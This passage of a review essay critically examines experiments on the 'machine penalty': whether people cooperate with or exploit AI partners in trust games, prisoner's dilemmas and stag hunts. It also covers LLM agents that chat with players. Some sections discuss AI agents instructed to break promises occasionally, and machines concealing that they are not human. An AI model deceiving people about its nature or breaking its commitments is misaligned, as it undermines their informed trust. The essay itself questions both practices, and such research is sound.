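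People's stated expectations fit this reading. They did not differ significantly between human and AI partners in any of the games. Among those who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI agent. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less certain than the one in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, both results would have fallen just short of significance, with p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051. When they repeated the trust game and Chicken with 636 more people and new descriptions of the agent, people still exploited it in the trust game, but the result for Chicken was less clear.

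A second mover might also feel they owe the first mover nothing, since the first mover stood to gain from cooperating. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner's cooperation was a pure kindness. The participant first decides whether to continue. The partner then decides whether to pass the choice back, which can't earn the partner anything extra and risks leaving it with nothing. If the partner passes the choice back, the participant can split the money at $1 each or take all $2. With a human partner, 43% chose the equal split, but only 22% did with an AI agent. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI agent.

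*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a relationship of unequal obligations, in which people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

### Why the stag hunt matters

People might also defect because they want to beat a machine. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, this motive is hard to distinguish from wanting more points, because defecting on a cooperator achieves both. In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator wins by 50 points to 0 but gives up the 100 points that both would have earned by cooperating. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the machine would accept the lower score.

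The stag hunt also tests for distrust, since cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. People who doubted the machine should have taken the safe 50 points. But 80% cooperated with the AI agent and 86% with a person, a difference that was not significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people cooperate less with AI only when they can gain by exploiting its cooperation.

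This is probably too strong. With about 100 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a penalty of 16 percentage points for the AI agent to an advantage of five. Among the participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with an AI agent, a difference that was significant in a one-tailed test. Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to participants being less confident in their prediction about the AI agent, but lower confidence is itself a mild form of distrust.

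A larger experiment found a gap of the same size. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 1,936 people played a stag hunt in which cooperating also requires 50% confidence that the partner will cooperate. Participants cooperated with a human partner in 76% of cases and with ChatGPT in 70%, a clearly significant difference. So distrust probably does exist, but this six-point gap is small compared with the 41-point gap among second movers in the trust game.

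Exploitation can also increase without changing the overall cooperation rate much. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and predicted each partner's move. They cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI 47.8%, which was not a significant difference. But they exploited AI more often, defecting while expecting cooperation in about 15% of all choices involving a human and 21% of those involving an AI. This was largely offset by less defection out of apparent distrust, as participants defected while expecting defection in about 35% of choices with humans and 31% with AI.

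Bazazi and colleagues treat defecting while expecting defection as a sign of distrust, but a selfish player would also defect then, so the measure detects exploitation better than distrust. They also gave the partners gender labels. People cooperated most with partners labelled female, whether human or AI, and least with those labelled male. Exploitation was most common against AI partners labelled female. Men cooperated less with AI than with humans (43% against 48%), but women cooperated almost equally with both.

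### Does the penalty disappear with repetition?

Repetition should reduce the penalty, because a machine that keeps cooperating gives people evidence that they can trust it, and one that retaliates lowers the long-run payoff from exploiting it. With Karpus and colleagues' payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a grim trigger player stops being worthwhile once the continuation probability δ reaches 30/70, or about 0.43.

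To test this, researchers have to separate how a machine plays from what people believe about it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, did so by giving about half of their 698 participants false information. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or with S++, the learning algorithm described earlier, and there were no messages. The participants fell into four groups:

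| | Told the partner is human | Told the partner is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner is S++** | 160 people | 188 people |

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot S++ and 41% with other people, averaged across what the researchers had told them about their partner. Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while people's cooperation with S++ stayed roughly level. Participants who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not they were right, and the gap lasted throughout the game.

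S++ therefore drew more cooperation than a human partner only when participants thought it was human. When they knew it was a machine, it drew less cooperation than a known human for much of the game and caught up only near the end, because cooperation between people had fallen. These figures measure only the participants' cooperation, not how often S++ cooperated in return. In earlier experiments, people and S++ seldom reached joint cooperation without messages.

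The label made no significant difference in the first round. In rounds 2 and 3, participants cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had done so far, including after it had defected. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, people were more willing to cooperate after a defection if they knew that their partner was a program. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe their effect as a prior bias that experience does not correct, but such a bias should have appeared in the first round, before participants had seen any moves. The experiment can't show whether distrust of bots or willingness to exploit them caused the later gap, because the analysis compares participants' choices, not their expectations.

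S++'s own learning may have helped to sustain the gap. Participants who knew that they were playing with a bot defected more, which lowered S++'s aspiration level further, and S++ is less likely to try for joint cooperation when its aspiration level is lower. Some of the penalty late in the game may therefore be a response to how S++ had begun to play.

Other experiments also suggest that whether a partner is a person or a machine still matters when the game is repeated. Blonski and colleagues found that people's cooperation depended on the type of opponent as well as on its strategy. In *Exploiting the machine*, a laboratory experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), an artificial agent made decisions on behalf of a real person. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human partner in one-shot games, but less likely in games with a fixed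 number of rounds. They were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate.

This result fits poorly with the idea that people exploit machines because they need not fear the consequences, since a one-shot game has no later consequences. A known ending, near which people tend to defect anyway, may give them more opportunities for exploitation. If they expect an agent to keep cooperating for longer than a person would, or feel less reluctant to be the first to defect, they may defect on it in more rounds.

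The machine penalty can be avoided in repeated play, though. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors*, most people continued to cooperate with an AI that kept its word. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that language models can overcome the penalty in games with communication.

### Less exploitation in Japan

Most studies of exploitation have recruited people in Western countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments, and compared the results with those of the American participants in the original study.

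| | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, second movers who cooperated** | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated** | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In Japan, neither difference between human and AI partners was significant. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who had exploited a person rated their guilt at 1.5, while Japanese participants felt about equally guilty about exploiting either kind of partner.

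In the trust game, Karpus and colleagues found a smaller gap between cooperation with people and cooperation with AI agents in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically clear. These data do not establish their conclusion that exploitation is absent in Japan. When they combined the two games and looked at people in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI agent. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it was real.

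The two groups also came from different online labour markets, and the Japanese experiment took place in the summer of 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic probably does not explain the trust game result, because Americans who played the game during the pandemic also exploited AI agents.

Guilt may explain the difference between the countries, but the study shows only a correlation. It measured guilt after people had chosen, so it can't show that expecting guilt stopped anyone from defecting. Karpus and colleagues mention earlier research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe robots can experience emotions. Other possible explanations are that people in Japan care more about their reputation, even with a machine, or think more readily of a person who might benefit from the machine's earnings.

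### When a language model decides for a person

In the full experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT made decisions for real people, who received the resulting payoffs. The 2,905 participants, recruited in Britain, played five one-shot games. In the main comparison, each participant made two choices, one for if the other person decided for themselves and one for if ChatGPT decided on that person's behalf.

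| | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the partner in the trust game** | 74% | 62% |
| **Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6** | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| **Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma** | 56% | 49% |
| **Cooperated in the stag hunt** | 76% | 70% |
| **Chose the most popular option in a matching game** | 69% | 60% |
| **Amount offered when sharing 10 units** | 4.81 | 4.53 |

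All of these differences were significant. Prior experience with ChatGPT did not reduce them, and letting participants adjust it to their own preferences did not change them.

Distrust played a larger part here than in Karpus and colleagues' first study. The share of people who trusted their partner fell by 12 percentage points, while the amount they returned to a trusting partner fell by only about 8%. Participants also rated ChatGPT as somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than people. Returns likely fell so little partly because keeping the money in this study hurt a real person. But the studies also differ in other ways. Participants here saw the two kinds of partner side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat them differently, and they knew they were facing ChatGPT instead of an unnamed agent designed to reason like people.

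Some of the distrust was misplaced. This version of ChatGPT, from early 2023 and since superseded, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. But it returned little in the trust game, so people were right to trust it less there. The experiment gave no feedback between games, so people could not learn how it behaved. Dvorak and colleagues note that repeated play might correct such mistakes.

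How much the label matters also depends on the setting. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that in groups where members saw only the total result, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not.

### Is it wrong to exploit a machine?

Exploiting a machine that can't be hurt may be reasonable, and Karpus and colleagues accept in their first study that it may be rational in many situations. If the machine's points go to nobody, defecting on a cooperative machine in their prisoner's dilemma gives the person 100 points instead of 70 and leaves no one worse off. A person who feels no guilt about this has not obviously made a mistake.

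If the machine is acting for someone, however, the same defection lowers the combined earnings of the player and that person from 140 points to 100. Most machines outside a laboratory act for someone, such as the passenger in a self-driving car or the customer of a negotiating program.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviews the instructions of more than 160 studies and finds that they differ greatly in what happens to the machine's earnings and what participants know about it. In an experiment with 1,198 people, participants showed much more concern for a machine's payoff, and were more likely to return its cooperation, when they knew a person would receive the money than when they knew nobody would. When they had no information about who would receive it, they showed little concern, and their answers suggested that they believed whatever suited them. The size of the machine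 penalty in any one study may therefore depend partly on its instructions.

However, knowing that someone benefits does not always remove the penalty. It persisted in experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and in repeated games run by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues. In one version of their trust game, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. An institution may seem less deserving than an individual, but participants could not claim that exploiting the agent hurt nobody.

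People also have a selfish reason not to exploit a machine in repeated games. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who cooperated more with their partner also earned more (the correlation was 0.58 when the partner was S++ and 0.52 when it was a person). Cooperating may not have caused the higher earnings, since a cooperative partner makes both more likely. But a machine that retaliates can make exploitation unprofitable, and one that learns may become less cooperative with everyone it meets later. Karpus and colleagues warn against publicising that AI will always be benevolent, because people would then know they could exploit it safely.

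### Should machines hide what they are?

If people cooperate less with a partner because they know it is a machine, hiding that fact could improve cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues discuss Google Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and imitated human hesitations so well that people could take it for a person. Critics called this deceitful and demanded that machines identify themselves at the start of a conversation.

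The argument for concealment is that both sides may gain from it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare it to orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen to keep the jury's prejudices from affecting its choice. People might accept a similar rule for machines if they valued the extra cooperation enough. But the jury knows that the screen is hiding information, while a machine that passes as human leads people to believe something false. Blind auditions are also fairer to the musicians, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues do not think people owe machines this kind of fairness.

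The main difficulty with letting a machine pass as human is consent, because asking people for permission would reveal that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance, and they leave open whether such a policy would be ethical or acceptable.

In some conditions of an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants knew that the other person could delegate the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether they had. Participants expected others to delegate often, and people delegated 41% of decisions. Yet participants behaved much as they did towards a known human, with no sign of a penalty. A general warning that some partners may be machines could therefore avoid the penalty without directly lying to anyone.

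Hiding that a partner is a machine might not work for long. The games had only one round each, and participants saw no written messages from their partner. When independent raters read the reasons that people and ChatGPT gave for their decisions, they recognised ChatGPT more often than chance in four of the five games. People might also become more suspicious as they learn how common machines are. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Gruetzner, 2026), participants paid to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task. They punished people who only claimed not to have used a model more harshly than people who had actually not used one, which suggests that they doubted the claims.

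Suspicion that a partner is a machine would also harm human partners. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, participants cooperated less with people whom the researchers had falsely labelled as bots. If bots commonly hid that they were machines, people might start treating strangers the same way. Karpus and colleagues raise this concern too, although Dvorak and colleagues' results show no sign of it so far.

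Concealing that a partner is a machine raised cooperation by about ten percentage points in the best experiment on the question, which seems too small a benefit to justify these risks as a general policy. Regulations may also forbid concealment in some cases. Dvorak and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content, but argue that disclosure should come with measures that increase trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

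Disclosure needs to be paired with something more than advice to ignore the label. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told a further 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants cooperated no more than people who had not received this advice. Telling people truthfully who receives the machine's earnings looks more promising, at least where distrust is not the main problem. Rewards and punishments might also help, but researchers have tested them mostly in groups.

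## Open conversation with a language model

S# had only 19 set phrases, and the people who played with it did not know it was a machine. A large language model can discuss the game in ordinary language, answer questions and respond to complaints, which might lead people to cooperate with it even when they know it is a machine. In two large experiments, people who could talk to a language model cooperated with it about as often as people who talked to each other cooperated. It is less clear how much of this was due to the conversation.

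### One chat is nearly enough

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven supergames each, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and δ = 0.8. There were four groups, and everyone who played with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, knew that it was an AI:

- One group played with GPT-5.2 and could not chat.
- One could chat with GPT-5.2 for three minutes before the first round of each supergame.
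- One could chat with GPT-5.2 for two minutes before every round.
- One chatted before every round with another person.

People could write whatever they liked. GPT-5.2 had access only to the chat and moves of the current supergame, so it started each supergame with no information about the participant. The first three columns of the table show the participants' own cooperation.

| Partner | All rounds | First round of each supergame | Last three supergames | Joint cooperation, all rounds |
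|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, no chat** | 49% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.2, one chat** | 84% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| **GPT-5.2, chat every round** | 85% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| **Human, chat every round** | 76% | 83% | 80% | 69% |

Cooperation was 35 percentage points higher with a single conversation with a language model, and chatting before every round added less than one point. More talk seems to help more between people. In Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler's (2024) experiment, which used the same payoffs, people who chatted before every round cooperated 11 points more than people who chatted only once.

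Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to restore cooperation after a defection, and that GPT-5.2 gave them little need to because it opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten supergames. But Dvorak and Fehrler's game also misreported one move in ten, which gave their participants more misunderstandings to clear up. And the people who could write to GPT-5.2 before every round did so in only 849 of 1,620 rounds.

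Joint cooperation was 14 percentage points higher between participants and GPT-5.2 than between two people who chatted as often, but participants' own cooperation was only about eight points higher. The gap between these two increases comes from rounds in which the participant cooperated and the partner did not, which made up about 2% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 7% with a human partner.

Cooperation broke down in 27% of supergames with one chat and 32% with chat before every round, compared with 64% without chat. The person defected first in 82% of the breakdowns with one chat, 95% of those with chat before every round, and all but one of those without chat.

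### Why so many people defected without chat

An estimated 40% of the people who could not chat always defected. Anwar and Georgalos liken this to Karpus and colleagues' finding that people exploit benevolent machines in one-shot games. If these people were trying to exploit GPT-5.2, they failed, because it mostly played tit for tat. With these payoffs, always defecting against tit for tat earns far less than always cooperating.

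Some of these people may have wanted to beat the machine however much it reduced their own payoff. Others may not have expected it to retaliate, or may not have worked out how much they would lose if it did. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, many people failed to find the best plan against the robot even though they knew its rule.

The chat may have worked so well simply because it told people how the partner would play. Of the chats before each supergame, 98% included a promise from GPT-5.2 to cooperate, about 95% included a threat to punish defection and 78% included an explanation of the payoffs. With these payoffs, people need little confidence in their partner to risk cooperating, and a clear statement of the partner's strategy could easily provide it. A printed card with the same information might have worked as well as a conversation, but no group received one.

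### Promises and threats

To check whether players did what they said, Anwar and Georgalos wrote rules for classifying the messages and a program to apply them. On messages not used to develop it, the program matched the final human labels for the stated strategy 87% of the time. The two human coders, working separately, had agreed with each other 77% of the time.

Some players offered to cooperate if their partner did too. When the partner had done so, or the game was just starting, these players cooperated in 94% of cases with one chat and 98% with repeated chat. Players who had threatened to punish a defection did so in only 50% of the 108 cases where the partner had just defected. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people keep their promises but their threats are largely bluff, and that people feel bound by a promise even when they make it to a machine.

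The figures don't support the last part of this claim, because they combine both speakers and GPT-5.2 made nearly all of these statements. Before a supergame, the model made this kind of conditional offer in 86% of cases and people in 5%. With repeated chat, the model made threats in 64% of cases and people in fewer than 2%. So the high rate mainly shows that GPT-5.2 does what it says it will do, which is valuable in a partner. It is weak evidence about whether people do the same.

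People's own promises were less reliable. In the human pairs, 85% of promises to cooperate were followed by cooperation in the next round, compared with 78% of messages without a promise, and the difference was not significant. People who talked to GPT-5.2 before every round stated a rule for their own play only 26 times, too few to draw a conclusion from, and followed it 22 times.

"Bluff" may also be the wrong word for GPT-5.2's threats. The model retaliated almost every time without chat, but chat let the players discuss a defection before the next move, and the model may have accepted an apology or offered a fresh start. If it warned "if you defect again, so will I" and both players then cooperated, the warning would probably be classified as an empty threat under this method, although the model had kept its word. The rate of empty threats is also uncertain. When the researchers classified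 a small sample by hand, they found that players had carried out 61% of their threats (14 of 23).

Chats with GPT-5.2 differed a lot from chats between people. People talking to each other typically wrote two words, and none of them mentioned punishment or made cooperation conditional. With GPT-5.2, people asked about their partner's plans more often (30% of their messages, compared with 17%) and discussed the points more often (14%, compared with 6%). They may have been adapting to the model's long messages about strategy. Two people could apparently reach an understanding without spelling it out, but they kept to it less well than people did with the model.

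### Did people cooperate unconditionally with the AI?

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated people's strategies from their moves.

| Estimated strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| **Tit for tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Grim trigger** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
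| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| **Punish for two rounds, then cooperate** | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |

The paper concludes that, with chat before every round, people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The shift away from tit for tat is statistically significant, but the shift towards unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062). Even in the group where unconditional cooperation was most common, more than half of the people fitted a strategy that responds to defection.

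The estimates are also based on little data, because few rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection when people could chat. An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, gives separate estimates for the last three supergames. In those supergames, only 12% of the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round fitted the strategy "always cooperate", and the others were spread almost evenly over four conditional strategies. If people had learned to trust the model unconditionally, the share who fitted "always cooperate" should have grown with experience.

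The estimates for GPT-5.2 itself have the same weakness. Its estimated share of grim trigger was 8% without chat, 43% with one chat and zero with chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos rightly attribute these differences to how people treated the model, which gave it more or less to respond to, and don't take them as evidence that chat changed its strategy.

### Was the AI really as good a partner as a person?

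The sessions without chat and the sessions with human pairs took place in a different laboratory from the other two groups, so both main comparisons, chat against no chat and AI against human, also compare laboratories. The change of laboratory is unlikely to account for the whole effect of chat, which is very large and in line with what happens between people. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 study by Maximilian Andres in which chat before play raised cooperation by 48 or 57 points, depending on the payoffs. But a difference between laboratories could easily produce the eight-point gap between GPT-5.2 and human partners.

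That gap just missed significance over all seven supergames (p = 0.051). In the last three, it shrank to three points (p = 0.56). Judging by the p-value, the true difference in those three could be anywhere from about seven points in favour of human partners to 13 in favour of GPT-5.2.

The study's conclusion changed with its human comparison group. The earlier version had the same two chat groups with GPT-5.2 but no human pairs, so Anwar and Georgalos used Dvorak and Fehrler's data for comparison. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants cooperated in 99% of rounds in the last three supergames when they chatted before every round, compared with 82% for people playing with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people don't trust an AI as they trust other people. They later added their own human pairs, who cooperated less than Dvorak and Fehrler's participants, and concluded that cooperation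 with the AI is no lower than between people.

The newer comparison is better. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants had only 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people had 120 seconds with GPT-5.2, and the misreported moves made Dvorak and Fehrler's a different game. Still, human pairs evidently vary enough that the same model can look better or worse than a person, depending on which pairs it is compared with.

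Anwar and Georgalos also say that the machine penalty disappears with communication. To show this, they would first have to find a penalty without communication, but they had no human pairs who played without chat to compare against. The only available comparison is with the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in which 63% of experienced players opened with cooperation in games where it was risk dominant, as it is here. Without chat, 58% of the people who played with GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation. This comparison is rough because the survey covers many different payoffs. It can't rule out a penalty, but it doesn't suggest a large one that the chat then removed.

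### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

GPT-5.2 had one fixed set of instructions. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, by Rahwan, Hu and eight co-authors, tested whether an AI's character matters as much as its ability to talk. They recruited 1,152 students at five Chinese universities in the spring of 2024 and used GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 80, R = 70, P = 40, S = 10), and both players wrote two short messages before each round.

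The students knew they had a new partner in each of the ten rounds. This was not a repeated dilemma in the usual sense, because nobody could reward or punish a partner later, and defecting always earned more.

The AI agents differed only in a few sentences of their instructions. The cooperative agent was told to care about its partner's points and feelings as well as its own. The selfish agent was told to care only about its own points. The fair agent was told to maximise its own points but also value fairness, while putting itself somewhat ahead of its partner. No agent was told which move to make or whether to keep a promise. The results in the table are for the half of the students who knew whether their partners were people or machines.

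| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the agent broke | Students' own cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 76% | 45% | – | – |
| **Fair agent** | 88% | 57% | 10% | 4 points lower |
| **Cooperative agent** | 81% | 68% | 0% | 17 points lower |
| **Selfish agent** | 80% | 79% | 72% | 27 points lower |

The four-point difference for the fair agent was not significant, and Rahwan and Hu conclude that it overcame the machine penalty. But students broke 57% of their agreements with the fair agent and 45% of those with people, a highly significant difference. The fair agent made up for this by reaching more agreements. Students made an agreement and kept it in about 38% of rounds with the fair agent (88% × 43%) and 42% with a human partner (76% × 55%).

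So a penalty remained, but it affected promise-keeping and not the overall cooperation rate. The fair agent's record did not justify it, since the agent kept nine out of ten agreements, while people kept just over half. Kiesler, Sproull and Waters had similarly found in 1996 that people were less loyal to a computer.

### Does a machine need to break promises?

Rahwan and Hu argue that the fair agent succeeded because it behaved like a person who is willing to cooperate but won't be taken advantage of. They combined the data for all three agents and found that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This finding doesn't justify designing agents to break promises, because the three agents also differed in their messages and aims, and nobody varied how often a fair agent broke its promises while keeping everything else the same.

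The payoffs also count against the idea. A student who defected gained 10 points if the partner cooperated (80 instead of 70) and 30 if the partner defected (40 instead of 10). Students therefore gave up the fewest points by cooperating with the agent that never broke a promise, but they cooperated with it less than with people or the fair agent. An occasional broken promise could not deter defection either, because the student would not meet that partner again.

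Students cooperated least with the cooperative agent, although they trusted it most. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its trustworthiness at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for other people. Distrust therefore does not explain the result, which fits the finding of Karpus and colleagues that people exploit machines they expect to cooperate.

Students rated the fair agent as more intelligent than the cooperative one, and across all three agents, students who rated their partners as more intelligent cooperated more. They may feel less free to take advantage of a partner that seems competent. Students also guessed that others cooperated more with the fair agent than with any other partner. Rahwan and Hu take this as a sign that the fair agent had established a norm of cooperation, but the students guessed after playing, so those who had cooperated may have assumed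 that others did too.

### Different students in different cities

A more basic problem with comparing the agents is that the groups were in different cities. Among the students who knew what their partners were, those who played with the fair agent were in Xi'an, and the other three groups were in Kunming. Women also made up 68% of the students who met the fair agent, compared with 48% of those in human pairs.

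The other half of the students, who knew only that their partners might be people or machines, help fill this gap. In that half, the human pairs and the students facing the fair agent were all in Xi'an and played on consecutive days, and their cooperation rates differed by only two points. Judging by their answers afterwards, most could tell whether their partner was a machine, so they were not simply mistaking the agent for a person. The finding that the fair agent did about as well as human partners therefore looks reasonably sound.

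The evidence for the cooperative agent's penalty is also sound, at least when students knew their partner's identity, because those students and the human pairs they were compared with were all in Kunming. But the study did not compare the fair and cooperative agents in the same city. Among students who did not know their partner's identity, the two agents differed by only four points, which was not significant. So the study's most striking claim, that people cooperate more with a fair agent than with a purely cooperative one, has the weakest support.

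Even the similarity between the fair agent and human partners is approximate. With disclosure, the 95% range for the difference runs from a penalty of 13 points to an advantage of five, which includes a penalty as large as the ten points that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found.

The same instructions can also produce different behaviour in different models. Rahwan and Hu had GPT-4 and three somewhat newer models play against copies of themselves under each set of instructions. Fair agents broke some promises whichever model they were based on, with GPT-4 agents doing so least often and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents most often.

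### Why some experiments find a machine penalty and others don't

These results seem to contradict the experiments that found a machine penalty. The table compares the main ones.

| Experiment | Could the players talk? | Same partner in later rounds? | Machine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Karpus and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma** | No | No | 13 points |
| **Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues** | No | Yes | About 10 points |
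| **Blonski and colleagues, program imitating people** | No | Yes | 12 to 23 points |
| **Rahwan and Hu, cooperative agent** | Yes | No | 17 points |
| **Rahwan and Hu, fair agent** | Yes | No | No clear difference |
| ***When communicative AIs are cooperative actors*** | Yes | Yes | None if the AI kept its word |
| **Anwar and Georgalos** | Yes | Yes | None |

The most obvious difference between the experiments is whether they allowed talk. All three experiments without it found a penalty, while three of the four results with it show no clear penalty. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2025 study by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games. But the cooperative agent and the fair agent both talked, and students rated the cooperative agent's messages more highly, so talk alone is not enough.

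Repetition explains much less. Penalties appeared both in one-shot games and in games of 50 rounds or more, and the fair agent did well without repetition. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty only when the game was repeated.

Payoffs may affect the size of the penalty. One way to compare them is to divide the extra points from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) by what each player gains when both cooperate instead of defecting (R − P). This ratio is 30/40 = 0.75 for Karpus and colleagues, 30/50 = 0.60 for Blonski and colleagues, 7/13 = 0.54 for Anwar and Georgalos and 10/30 = 0.33 for Rahwan and Hu. By this measure, players in the two experiments with open conversation had the least temptation to defect. But temptation can't fully explain the size of the penalty, because the cooperative agent faced a large penalty even at the lowest ratio.

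The participants differed too. Karpus and colleagues found a clear penalty among online workers in the United States but not in Japan, so results from students in England or China may not apply elsewhere. People may also have become used to talking to machines since the earlier experiments, although Dvorak and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT did not reduce the penalty.

Someone who expects a language model to cooperate may feel safe cooperating with it, or safe exploiting it. Barak et al. (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied a game in which players try to guess a number based on everyone's guesses. *When Trust Collides* (2025) varied people's beliefs about their partner more directly, by giving language models different declared identities in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it had only 30 participants, too few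 to detect a ten-point penalty with any confidence.

The last candidate explanation is the AI's predictability, which probably matters in combination with retaliation. GPT-5.2 told people that it would cooperate if they did and punish them if they didn't, and its moves mostly matched what it said. In a repeated game, this makes defection a poor choice. The cooperative agent was even more predictable, but people could predict that it would not punish them for defecting.

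Predictable kindness might do better if people could choose their partners, because a reliable machine could gain from being picked again. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran partner-choice experiments with 675 people and language-model bots that they describe as excessively prosocial. They found that this trait changed how trust developed.

Talk combined with a credible threat of retaliation best explains the results in repeated games. It doesn't explain the results with the fair agent, which could not retaliate later, so how people judge a partner's character may also matter.

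### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary them within one experiment. They could randomly assign people in one laboratory to a human partner or a language model, with the same payoffs, a random ending and the same time to talk. Some pairs would not communicate, some would chat once, and in others people would see only a written statement of their partner's rule. The partner would play either tit for tat or always cooperate. Human partners would be instructed to follow the same rules, as the hidden partners were in the Block Dilemma experiment by Whiting and colleagues, so that people and machines would be equally predictable.

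If conversation itself removes the penalty, the gap between human and machine partners should close with chat but not with the written statement. If people only need to know the rule, both chat and the statement should close it. If retaliation removes the penalty, the gap should be small with a partner that plays tit for tat, even when the players can't communicate, and remain with a partner that always cooperates.

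Asking people before their first move what they expect their partner to do would help distinguish distrust from exploitation. Anwar and Georgalos propose measuring such beliefs in future work. Such an experiment would also have to be larger than theirs. Their comparison of human and AI partners had a margin of error of about eight points either way, and halving it would take roughly four times as many people per group.

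## Taking turns and coordinating without an agreement

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who want to cooperate have one obvious outcome to aim for, and the difficulty is trusting each other. Other games have several good outcomes, so players who want to cooperate can still fail by aiming for different ones. If they can't communicate, they need a convention, a shared pattern such as taking turns, to determine which outcome they choose.

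### Why goodwill is not enough

The standard example is the battle of the sexes. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, a couple choose separately between football and ballet. Both want to go together, but player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers ballet. Player 1's points come first:

| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
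| **Player 1 chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If both players insist on their favourite, they end up in different places and get nothing. They also get nothing if both give way, because player 1 then goes to the ballet and player 2 to the football. Two players who each toss a coin meet half the time and average 4.25 points each per round. Always choosing football earns the pair 17 points a round, but player 1 gets 10 of them. Taking turns earns the same total and gives each player an average of 8.5.

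Once both players take turns, neither needs to threaten the other, because a player who breaks the pattern gets 0 points in that round instead of 7 or 10. This is true even in the last round, so a known ending doesn't undermine turn-taking as it does cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Getting started is the hard part, because the players need the same idea of whose favourite comes first and what to do after a success. If one player repeats the choice that worked and the other switches every round, they choose the same option only half the time.

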